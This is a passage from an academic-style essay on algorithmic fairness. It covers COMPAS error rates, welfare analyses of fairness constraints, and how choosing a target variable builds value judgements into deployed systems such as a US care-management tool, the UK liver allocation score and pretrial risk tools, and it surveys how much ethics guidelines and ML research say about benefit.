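This is roughly what happened with COMPAS. Chouldechova studied 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. With those base rates, even equal false negative rates would have left Black defendants with a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap. ProPublica was therefore right that the error rates were unequal, even though the predictive values were similar, as Northpointe, the company that made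 COMPAS, had said.

Suppose the court reduces the false positive rate in Group 1 to 20% and keeps the predictive value the same. It can then flag only 60 harmless people and 90 reoffenders. Compared with the table, it wrongly flags 80 fewer people but misses 120 more reoffenders. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the change is a large improvement, because it avoids 720 units of harm and causes 120. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it does more harm than good. The court could instead close the gap by wrongly flagging about 187 more people in Group 2, but this would lower the predictive value there and help nobody in Group 1.

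Ordinary machine learning often achieves roughly equal predictive value without special effort, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank can satisfy a closely related requirement while discriminating on purpose. If the bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history, the scores may predict default equally well for both races. The bank can then refuse creditworthy minority applicants because they live in high-risk areas.

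The incompatibility result is too narrow to prove that fairness depends on values, though it is sometimes taken as proof. It doesn't apply when the groups have the same base rate or when the program produces no false positives. When it does apply, it shows that the court has to give something up, but not what should guide the choice. The court could pick a metric by tossing a coin, without taking any view of what is good or owed. But it then couldn't give a useful answer to a harmless defendant who asks why it chose a metric that allows a 47% chance of flagging people like him. The result therefore supports the presupposition claim mainly as a claim about what the court needs to justify its choice.

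### Fairness constraints that help nobody

Economists often judge a policy by what it does for people's welfare, and Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, apply this approach to classifiers. They imagine a planner who distributes a good, such as loans, so as to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utility:

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the planner gives it. Hu and Chen prove that for any set of decisions a classifier makes, there are weights that would lead the planner to make the same decisions. In their solution, each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much that person gains from the good. If a loan would help Ana twice as much as Ben, her welfare gets half the weight of his. The developers may never have had these weights in mind, and the weights depend on the utilities we assume. They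 are still useful, because a critic can ask whether the developers would defend them.

Hu and Chen's main result is a proof that tightening a fairness constraint can make both groups worse off, including the one that was already worse off, and also makes the classifier less accurate. Suppose that a bank approves loans for 50% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2, and that under a stricter constraint it approves 40% and 28%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, but both groups get fewer loans. Hu and Chen find examples when they compare men and women in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. A developer who always prefers the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, a planner should prefer it too.

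This shows what can happen but not how often. The constraint they tighten is a mathematically convenient proxy for the gap in approvals, although they argue that the same result holds for many similar constraints. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are approved, which assumes that approval is good for everyone who gets it.

Parfit's levelling-down worry about equality therefore also applies to software. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with a program that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. To put numbers on the example, suppose the program catches 70% of future cases in Black patients and 90% in white patients. Doctors could tell it to flag more Black patients in doubtful cases, which might raise their figure to 80% but would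 cause more false alarms. If raising it further would cause an unacceptable number of false alarms, doctors could still make the rates equal by telling the program to flag fewer white patients, lowering their figure to 80%. The program would then miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

No sensible doctor would deliberately make one group's results worse just to match another's, but software can do it automatically. The metric requires only that the two groups' rates be equal, and developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that satisfies it. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy means changing the decisions about which the program is least confident. Some of these decisions are about people in the group that is doing better, so that group's results get worse.

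Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits narrowed the gap between groups partly by improving results for the disadvantaged group and partly by worsening them for the advantaged group. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate in every group. Developers may not notice this, because the usual reports give only the difference between groups, not each group's rate.

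A lower rate for the advantaged group isn't always a waste. If a hospital can scan only 500 people, an extra place for one group means one fewer for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that their toolkit tests don't show whether the losses were necessary. They propose instead a minimum rate for every group, and report that this can improve results for disadvantaged groups without making them worse for anyone else. A hospital might require the program to catch at least 85% of future cancers in each group, which it couldn't achieve by neglecting white patients. But somebody has to choose the 85% and decide how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to reach it.

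Fairness can also look better in a welfare model than in a single round of decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues consider what happens when applicants return to a lender after its earlier decisions have changed their credit scores. A loan may pay for training that leads to a better job, or it may leave the borrower in debt. They compare egalitarian fairness, which minimises the difference between the groups' average costs, with a version inspired by Rawls, which minimises the cost to whichever group is worse off. Under the Rawlsian version, giving more weight to fairness never lowers any group's approval rate. It can also reduce the lender's losses in the long run, if borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group cost the lender less to serve after a loan than after a refusal.

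This is encouraging, but it depends on how the lender measures its losses. If it counts only wrong predictions, its measured losses can fall because applicants have become less able to repay, since outcomes are easy to predict when everyone defaults.

### When better prediction is worth less than wider access

Companies and governments usually try to improve these systems by making their predictions more accurate. Whether this is worth the money depends on what else the money could do. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study agencies that use predictions to find the people most in need, such as jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. An agency can buy better predictions, or it can hire more caseworkers and interview more people. They compare the two with the prediction-access ratio:

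$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{marginal value of expanding access}}{\text{marginal value of better prediction}}$$

The system's value is the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. Access is the share of the population it can screen, and prediction quality is the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the model explains. A ratio of 3 means that screening one more percent of the population finds about three times as many of the worst-off as explaining one more percent of the variation. In that case, the agency should hire caseworkers to screen more people, even if this costs twice as much as improving the model.

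In their mathematical model, better prediction matters most when existing predictions are almost useless or almost perfect. In between, screening more people usually does at least as much good. This holds in the conditions they say are typical of current systems, where predictions explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the agency can screen roughly as many people as it wants to find. They found the same pattern in administrative records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers.

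More accurate predictions can even make things worse if the agency has to wait for them. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, consider a planner who gathers information about people while some of them lose their homes or drop out of school. Suppose a tenant has a 20% chance of eviction each month, and a housing voucher would prevent it completely. Over six months, a voucher given now has a $1-0.8^6$, or 74%, chance of preventing an eviction. If the city waits three months to be surer of its predictions, there is a 49% chance that the tenant has already lost her home. If she hasn't, the voucher has only a 49% chance of preventing an eviction over the remaining three months.

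Waiting can also make it harder to rank the tenants who are left. Those at the highest risk are the easiest to identify, but they are also the first to go, so the remaining tenants are more alike. Shirali and colleagues show that this effect is stronger when people's risks are more unequal. The city's prediction for each tenant can therefore become more accurate while its ranking of the tenants gets worse.

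A comparison of error rates between groups would not reveal any of this. Both papers define a benefit before they start, and their conclusions depend on that definition. Shirali and colleagues assume that helping someone at higher risk never does less good than helping someone at lower risk. This would be false if a voucher could not help the people at highest risk. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count everyone below the cut-off equally, so finding someone just below it is worth as much as finding the person in greatest need. They also assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable if screening means the offer of a meeting with a caseworker, but if it means a visit from a fraud investigator, screening more people would mainly harm more people.

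## Deployed systems: how judgements of value enter through the target

Somebody has to choose what a system will predict before anyone can calculate its error rates. Builders rarely have data on the outcome they care about, so they choose a target variable to stand in for it. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give examples from courts and child welfare agencies. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their tools are trained on records of who was arrested again. One tool for child welfare agencies, which want to know which children will come to harm, predicts which children the authorities will place in foster care.

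A target can be wrong because it doesn't track what it stands for, which is a factual mistake that researchers can test for. When they checked the foster care tool, for instance, they found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. But even if a target measures exactly what the owners wanted, other people may think the owners should have wanted something else. Accuracy tests can't settle that disagreement, so it matters more to the presupposition claim.

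| System | What it predicts | What that stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Care management software (US) | Cost of a patient's care next year | Need for extra care |
| Liver allocation (UK) | Survival over five years, with and without a transplant | Benefit from a transplant |
| Pretrial risk scores (US) | Missed court dates and new arrests | Danger of releasing a defendant |
| Hiring software | Personality, or ratings by supervisors | Ability to do the job |
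| Facial recognition | Whose face is in a picture | Identity of someone the user wants to find |

### Cost in place of need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and time with nurses. Places are expensive, so the hospitals use software to decide whom to consider. Health systems apply such software to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

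Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used program using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The program scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost in the coming year, and it didn't use race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

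A common test of such scores is whether people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Here $R$ is the score, $Y$ is the outcome the auditor compares, and $E$ means the average. If $Y$ is cost, the program roughly passes, since at the median score Black patients later averaged $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. But it fails badly if $Y$ is the number of chronic illnesses, since at the 97th percentile of the score Black patients averaged 4.8 and white patients 3.8.

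The results differ because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel or take time off work. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or get different treatment from them. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

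They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model put in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

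A hospital that switches from the target in the top row to the one in the bottom row selects patients who account for more of the illness and less of the spending. Whether it should switch depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues say cost is a reasonable target, because one aim of these programmes is to save money. But they add that the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital that cared only about saving money might prefer to predict avoidable cost.

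This could look like a simple measuring error, because the programme was supposed to find people in need and cost turned out to be a poor measure of need. Noticing that doesn't require a theory of value. Coston and colleagues would say that the programme was not valid, meaning that it didn't predict what people thought it predicted. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), however, argues that ordinary validity checks would have missed the problem, because they would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. It argues that cost fails because it isn't "an ethically adequate stand-in for need" when access to care is unequal.

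The measuring-error view is right once somebody has decided that the programme is for people in need, but it doesn't help with that decision or with how to measure need. Counting chronic conditions gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure, which few patients would accept. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care. If some of those patients are too ill to benefit, a hospital has to choose between helping the worst off and helping those it can do most for.

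Obermeyer thinks the problem also occurs outside software. In a talk reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, he gave an example that involved no machine learning: the US government distributed pandemic relief to hospitals in proportion to their revenue.

The company that made the care management programme repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the old target, and 7,758 more under the new one, a fall of 84%. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company, Optum, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals also rely on other data and on doctors' expertise. The hospital's records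 support this reply only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, against 18.3% in a simulation that filled places at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised Black patients' share to 29.2%.

The repair didn't spread as far as the researchers hoped. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased programs were still in use and that many developers still sold predictions of cost as predictions of need. He recommended that public health programmes pay only for software whose makers disclose what it predicts.

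American law now covers part of this problem. A 2024 federal rule forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. Before the May 2025 compliance deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that changes at the US Department of Health and Human Services had left the department's enforcement plans unclear. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) doesn't list the section on decision tools among the provisions the court voided. In June 2026 the department announced that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against discrimination by race, age and disability. Since the rule concerns discrimination, it would be harder to use against a program that overlooked sick people of every group equally.

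### Who benefits from a new liver

In March 2018 the UK began to offer many donated livers through a national scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that the aim is to give each liver to the patient who will benefit most. The scheme calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 28 facts about the patient and the donor. In effect, the score is

$$E[\min(T_1, 5)] - E[\min(T_0, 5)]$$

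where $T_1$ is how many years the patient would live with the transplant and $T_0$ is how many without it. The 5 means that the score ignores anything that happens after five years. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the developers chose five years because longer records weren't readily available.

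Suppose that three people are waiting for one liver. The oldest has other illnesses that would shorten his life even after a transplant.

| Expected years of life | Aged 70 | Aged 60 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Without a transplant, counting only the next five years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| With a transplant | 4 | 15 | 35 |
| With a transplant, counting only the next five years | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
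| Gain over the next five years | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain over a whole life | 3.5 | 13.5 | 30 |

A doctor who gives the liver to whoever would die soonest chooses the 70-year-old. The British score ranks the 60-year-old first, and a score without the five-year limit would rank the 30-year-old first. All three results are consistent with the same perfectly accurate forecasts.

Health services disagree about how to rank patients for transplants. Australia and Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, have traditionally ranked them by urgency. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) notes that the urgency score takes no account of deaths after a transplant, and that interest in ranking by years of life gained has grown. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of organ allocation in the United States,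 reports that the liver system there once gave weight to waiting time but later dropped it in favour of medical signs of severity. People who believe patients should be treated in the order they joined the list would object to that change even if it improved survival.

Part of the British problem was a factual mistake. A score that stops counting after five years is a poor way to maximise the years of life gained. In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the cap would understate the benefit to younger patients. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so for most groups the expected survival within the period the score counts is about 4.5 years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score therefore mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant, although its supporters had promised that it would also account for how well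 patients did after one.

TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* reports a BBC finding that younger patients were waiting on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant rejects the stronger claim that young adults cannot get a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 received a liver that way, and another 285 received one by other routes.

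There is also good evidence in the scheme's favour. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, which the scheme's developers published in 2024, found that deaths on the waiting list fell after the change and that patients lived longer after joining the list. The score may not explain all of the improvement, because the UK replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Ninety Month Review* also records that an untested change was accidentally introduced in September 2019 and affected how many patients appeared in the matching. Still, critics who want to return to the old system have to consider the people who might have died under it.

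Since 2018, livers have shifted from younger to older patients and death rates have evened out across the age range. An auditor who compares death rates between age groups would therefore report that the scheme had become fairer. One who counts years of life lost might report the opposite, because a patient who dies at 25 loses more years than one who dies at 65.

Some people object to measuring benefit in years at all. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, told the *Financial Times* that patients found the treatment of younger people particularly unfair because younger patients were often born with liver disease, whereas older patients had more often damaged their livers by drinking. Narayanan and colleagues take no position on whether blame should count, but they point out that no committee would want to set the penalty for drinking, so software that takes over these decisions tends to leave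 out such considerations and apply the form of utilitarianism that is easiest to calculate.

In his later essay, Narayanan connects this with a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that officials couldn't rank their values in the abstract. They learn how much they care about values such as speed or accuracy by choosing between particular policies. A housing office can work this way for years, giving some priority to local families and some to sick people without deciding exactly how the two compare. But software that learns from data needs a target before it can start. If officials don't supply one, engineers may choose whatever is easiest to measure, which is roughly how the British system for allocating livers came to use a five-year horizon.

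The liver scheme is a poor example of a system that meets all the FAT criteria. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, found that her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and that she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. More openness would have helped her, but what the health service discloses also matters. Its public information about the score prominently listed the 28 inputs. A reader could have studied that list without noticing the five-year limit, which had much more influence on who got a liver.

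The service did fix another fault when it revised the score in October 2022. The first version predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than similar patients without cancer, so the scheme rarely offered them livers. A wider review began later, and in April 2025 a group of patient charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the health service to publish it. NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations to patients that September. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease often diagnosed in early adulthood, strongly agreed in its *Response to the NLOS Review* that the scheme had to change.

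### Less crime, less jail, or neither

An unusually impressive result supports pretrial risk tools. Narayanan quotes a 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated using predictions instead of judges' decisions to choose whom to hold before trial. They found that a court could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

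If a city jails 1,000 defendants and those it releases commit 1,000 crimes, then at the top of the estimated range the tool could reduce crimes to 753 with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number jailed to 581 with the same number of crimes. Either is better than the present situation, however one weighs the harm of crime against the harm of jail, which is a strong argument for the tool. But the city still has to choose between them. If one crime is as bad as one jail stay, it should use the tool to release more people, because avoiding 419 jail stays is better than avoiding 247 crimes. If one crime is as bad as two jail stays, it should use the tool to prevent crime.

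Both options also leave hundreds of people in jail. This may be too many, as the survey by Stevenson and Mayson described earlier suggests, because it concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. The two findings are compatible, because Kleinberg and colleagues compared predictions with judges, while Stevenson and Mayson compared detention with release. A tool could choose better than a judge and still jail people without sufficient reason.

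The survey's estimate of how bad jail is may be wrong, because respondents had to imagine being in jail or being the victim of a crime, and people can be poor judges of experiences they haven't had. Respondents also traded one harm to themselves for another, whereas a court makes one person suffer for somebody else's safety. People who take rights seriously may think that this needs an even stronger justification than the survey suggests.

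The target is also a problem in tools that courts use to assess defendants. Police arrest people of some races more often than others, even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts arrests accurately can still be wrong about crime. Many tools also predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Missing a hearing is a different sort of harm from an assault, and a court that combines the two into one score has to decide how many missed hearings are as bad as one assault.

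Risk assessment has had mixed results in real courts. New Jersey adopted it in 2017, and Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention there. They caution that such falls are hard to credit to the tools, which courts often adopt along with other reforms. In Kentucky, risk assessment helped white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the tool was more biased than the judges. An audit of the scores alone would not have predicted this. California's voters rejected a proposal similar to New Jersey's after campaigners warned of inaccuracy and bias.

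These tools are not rare. By a 2019 count, more than 60% of Americans lived in places that used them.

### Equal errors in hiring and surveillance

Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, haven't let outsiders check whether the products can identify good workers. Part of the missing evidence concerns the target, which is what a product is built to measure or predict. Some products assess personality from recorded interviews, or from games that test how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. Others predict employers' past decisions or supervisors' ratings, which Obermeyer and colleagues note can reflect bias about race and gender. If supervisors rate women too low, a model can match the ratings perfectly and repeat the injustice. Even with unbiased ratings, an employer would still have to decide what to look for. A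 shop that wants staff who stay for years needs a different target from one that wants staff who sell a lot, although both would say they were looking for good workers.

Coston and colleagues argue that validity has to come before fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a model respects people's values without knowing what it measures. This seems right for hiring, since equal pass rates on the balloon game achieve little if patience in the game is unrelated to the job. The audits also cover one product at a time, so they cannot show that employers mostly impose such tests on applicants for badly paid work.

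The target in facial recognition is relatively uncontroversial, because everyone can agree on whose face is in a photograph. Researchers found that some systems made more mistakes with women and Black people, and reducing those mistakes can prevent harms such as wrongful arrests. But *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, points out that narrowing the gap doesn't address objections to oppressive uses of the technology.

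Suppose the police film a peaceful demonstration to make a list of everyone there. Their system recognises 95% of 1,000 white demonstrators but only 70% of 1,000 Black ones. The developer improves it until both figures are 95%. The police now have the names of 250 more Black demonstrators, and nobody has been taken off the list. If it was wrong to make the list, the improvement makes things worse for those 250 people, even though it satisfies the auditor. The case supports the insufficiency claim more than the presupposition claim, because the problem is what the police do with correct identifications.

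### Audits that led to repairs

Fairness audits can reveal a bad target. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem with cost by comparing Black and white patients, as a fairness audit does, and the same target had also harmed other people. In his Senate testimony, Obermeyer explained that poorer and rural patients also get less care than they need, so a program that predicts cost will overlook them too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, found that the difference between high-risk Black and white patients, by its own measure, was no longer statistically significant when chronic conditions replaced cost as the target.

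Narayanan lists several other repairs. Facebook changed how it chose the audience for some advertisements, Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program after finding that it was biased by gender, and a British police force altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He gives campaigners much of the credit, since companies and governments acted under public scrutiny and sometimes the threat of legal action. But he finds it surprisingly hard to name many cases in which treating the problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy.

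Some cases are hard to handle this way because people disagree about the goal. A 2016 investigation found that Amazon offered free same-day delivery to white residents' homes at more than double the rate for Black residents' homes. Amazon said it chose areas by cost and efficiency. It could have expanded the service until the gap disappeared, but Narayanan asks how far one company is responsible for correcting a long history of segregation, and thinks the public should debate the answer.

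In other cases, more accountability would have been the right remedy. Dutch authorities used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government. Narayanan cites the case as an example of what happens when people cannot appeal against accusations that often rest on bad data. The accused should have had a hearing, and no new theory of value was needed to see that. Agencies resist providing hearings because hearings require staff, and agencies often buy the software to save on staff.

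### How these cases came to light

Companies usually keep their software secret, and Obermeyer and colleagues could study the health program only because they had unusual access to its inputs, predictions and target. Most of the other cases became known because a journalist or a patient suspected something was wrong. These cases aren't a random sample of the systems in use, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion have a bad target. They can show that a competent, well-meaning team may settle a moral question by choosing a convenient column of data.

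Some kinds of harm are probably also more likely to come to light than others. Narayanan observes that discrimination provokes strong moral reactions and is relatively easy to measure in a centralised system. A program that treats every group equally badly leaves reporters no disparity to report. If so, the public record contains too few of the systems that matter most to the insufficiency claim, and their absence is only weak evidence that they are rare.

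Successful systems are also easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used data to decide which students to help, and graduation rates rose by seven percentage points. An early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin, by contrast, seems to have had little or no effect. Some systems fail for reasons that have little to do with values. Nobody disagreed that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was worth preventing, and hospitals across the United States used a model to warn doctors about it. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

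## What the field's own writings say about benefit

The hospitals that bought the sepsis model could say what good they hoped it would do, but critics complain that people who write about ethical AI, or who invent the methods behind it, seldom say what good they hope for. Several teams have checked this complaint by reading guidelines and research papers and counting the values in them.

### Ethics guidelines

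London and Heidari cite *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin and colleagues' survey of 84 guidelines, when they say that roughly half of ethics frameworks never mention a benefit. For the survey, one researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethics under eleven principles. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, appears in 41 documents, even though the researchers counted words such as "well-being", "peace" and "common good" towards it. The other 43, or 51%, don't mention it.

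The 41 documents rarely define benefit either. A few name human flourishing, happiness or economic prosperity. The documents also differ over who should benefit. Companies tend to mention their customers, while others mention everyone, humanity, the planet or "all sentient creatures". One trade association suggests that customer demand can prove a product does good. The video-interview tool would pass that test because its customers are the employers who buy it, not the applicants.

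These figures overstate the silence. Sixty of the 84 documents mention avoiding harm, so at most 24 can mention neither harm nor benefit. Anyone who forbids harm already has some view of what is bad for people, though some of the 60 may mention only computer security, which counted as avoiding harm. Passages on harm outnumber those on benefit by about 1.5 to 1, and most of those on harm take it to mean discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. Jobin and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to people's general tendency to give more weight to bad things. There may also be a good reason for it, since people who disagree about how to live can often agree that nobody should injure them.

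### Research on fairness and accountability

A research paper has more room than a guideline to explain what is good for people. *Four Years of FAccT*, by Benjamin Laufer and four other researchers, covers all 224 papers and extended abstracts that the FAccT conference published from 2018 to 2021. The researchers started with codes for fairness, accountability and transparency, then added one for long-term impact after trying the first three on a fifth of the papers. A paper could receive more than one code. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, accountability in 26%, transparency in 26% and long-term impact in 17%.

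Work on fairness focused on gaps in outcomes between groups, and only a few papers considered fair procedures. As the example of the vaccine and the poison showed, a researcher can measure such a gap without knowing whether the outcome is good for anyone. Work on accountability focused on self-governance, such as audit tools and industry standards, and largely ignored regulation and enforcement, although a company that only audits itself is not accountable in Bovens's sense.

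The researchers also counted words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list that psychologists use to detect appeals to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Of 48,473 matches, 53.5% came under fairness and 16.7% under care, which includes words such as "health", "help" and "harm". This is suggestive, but papers at a conference named after fairness were likely to use the word a lot. Word counts are also crude. The dictionary lists "group" and "community" under loyalty, although the researchers think these papers usually use them to discuss fairness.

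A survey gives a little evidence about what members of the field thought was missing. The researchers emailed 918 people connected with the conference, and 60 replied. Thirty-six answered a question about which other values the conference should address, and their suggestions included benevolence, care, dignity and preventing harm. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Such a small group of volunteers may not be typical, but if the wider field is this uniform, that could partly explain its silence about what is good, because people who already agree on that have less reason to write it down.

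### Papers that invent the methods

Most research in machine learning isn't about ethics. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied how researchers justify this work. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences with all the qualities each one presented as desirable. Two people annotated 40% of the papers separately and agreed 87% of the time. The team also judged how well each paper connected its work to a need in society.

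| Connection to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention one | 68% |
| Mentions one but doesn't justify the connection | 17% |
| Partly justifies the connection | 11% |
| Rigorously justifies the connection | 4% |

Only two of the 100 papers mentioned any possible harm, although some were about swapping faces in videos or identifying people in pictures. The most common values were performance (96% of papers), generalization to new data (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons, and the annotators are unlikely to have missed these values because they were looking for them.

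Many of these papers had no obvious need for a paragraph about society, since a faster algorithm may have many uses. But Birhane and colleagues argue that even "performance" involves a choice about whose interests count. The papers measured it as the average share of correct predictions, weighting every prediction equally. Suppose that 95 of every 100 patients belong to a majority group, and a program is right about 99% of them but only 60% of the rest. It scores 97%, which would look excellent in a table of results that didn't report the two groups separately.

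The team chose famous papers to show what the field rewards, so the sample is not typical of machine learning. The figures are good evidence that a researcher could become very successful without defending any view of benefit in print, but weaker evidence about what ordinary papers contain.

### Signs of change since 2019

Some conferences, including NeurIPS, now ask authors to describe how their work affects society. According to *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), these statements often stress the benefits, perhaps because authors write them with reviewers in mind. Counting the statements would therefore show that more authors mention benefit, but not that more considered it when choosing what to work on.

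Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used lists of words to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Seven became more common in the AI subfields, but only two of the ten concern ethics or society, so the seven could include neither. The researchers also found that authors imply their values more often than they state them, which is a problem for any method that searches for words. Birhane and colleagues had already tested automatic methods and found that these methods favoured values that are easy to spot.

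In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 235 papers containing the word "trustworthiness" from FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, from 2018 to 2025. They used software to sort the papers into topics and coded 43 of them by hand. Transparency came up as a part of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43, accountability in 12 and safety in three. Among the 235, explanations and accountability had recently become more common topics, while ethics and norms had declined relative to other topics. Papers about fairness tended to give little attention to wider ethical themes. The shift in topics may not hold for the conferences as a whole, since the review only included papers containing the word "trustworthiness".

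Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, covered the same two conferences much more fully. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025, half from FAccT and AIES and half from AI safety, which focuses more on the reliability and possible dangers of advanced systems. One of them read each title and abstract and assigned up to three categories. The FAccT and AIES papers still dealt mainly with bias, injustice and other harms. About 95% of all the papers hardly engaged with the other field, and only 10% of those addressed what they call "normative and moral reasoning", compared with 31% of the 91 papers that either attacked the other field's approach or tried to connect the two.

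Researchers still ask whose values a system should follow, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields meet most directly on that question. But researchers can ask it without saying what is good for anyone, as the company does in *Slurry-as-a-Service*. The 10% figure may also be too low, because authors may discuss what is good for people in the body of a paper without mentioning it in the abstract.

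Researchers do sometimes give their reasons at length. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) examines how medical imaging uses foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. It reports detailed justifications both for using these models and for avoiding them. This fits the idea that people explain their values when they expect colleagues to disagree.

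### Two police projects for "social good"

Some data scientists say they want to do good. Universities run summer fellowships in "data science for social good", and a major data mining conference took a similar phrase as its theme in 2014. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, argues that this movement has no working definition of "good". People in the movement rely on rough ideas, such as that crime and poverty are bad, and assume they will recognise a good project when they see one.

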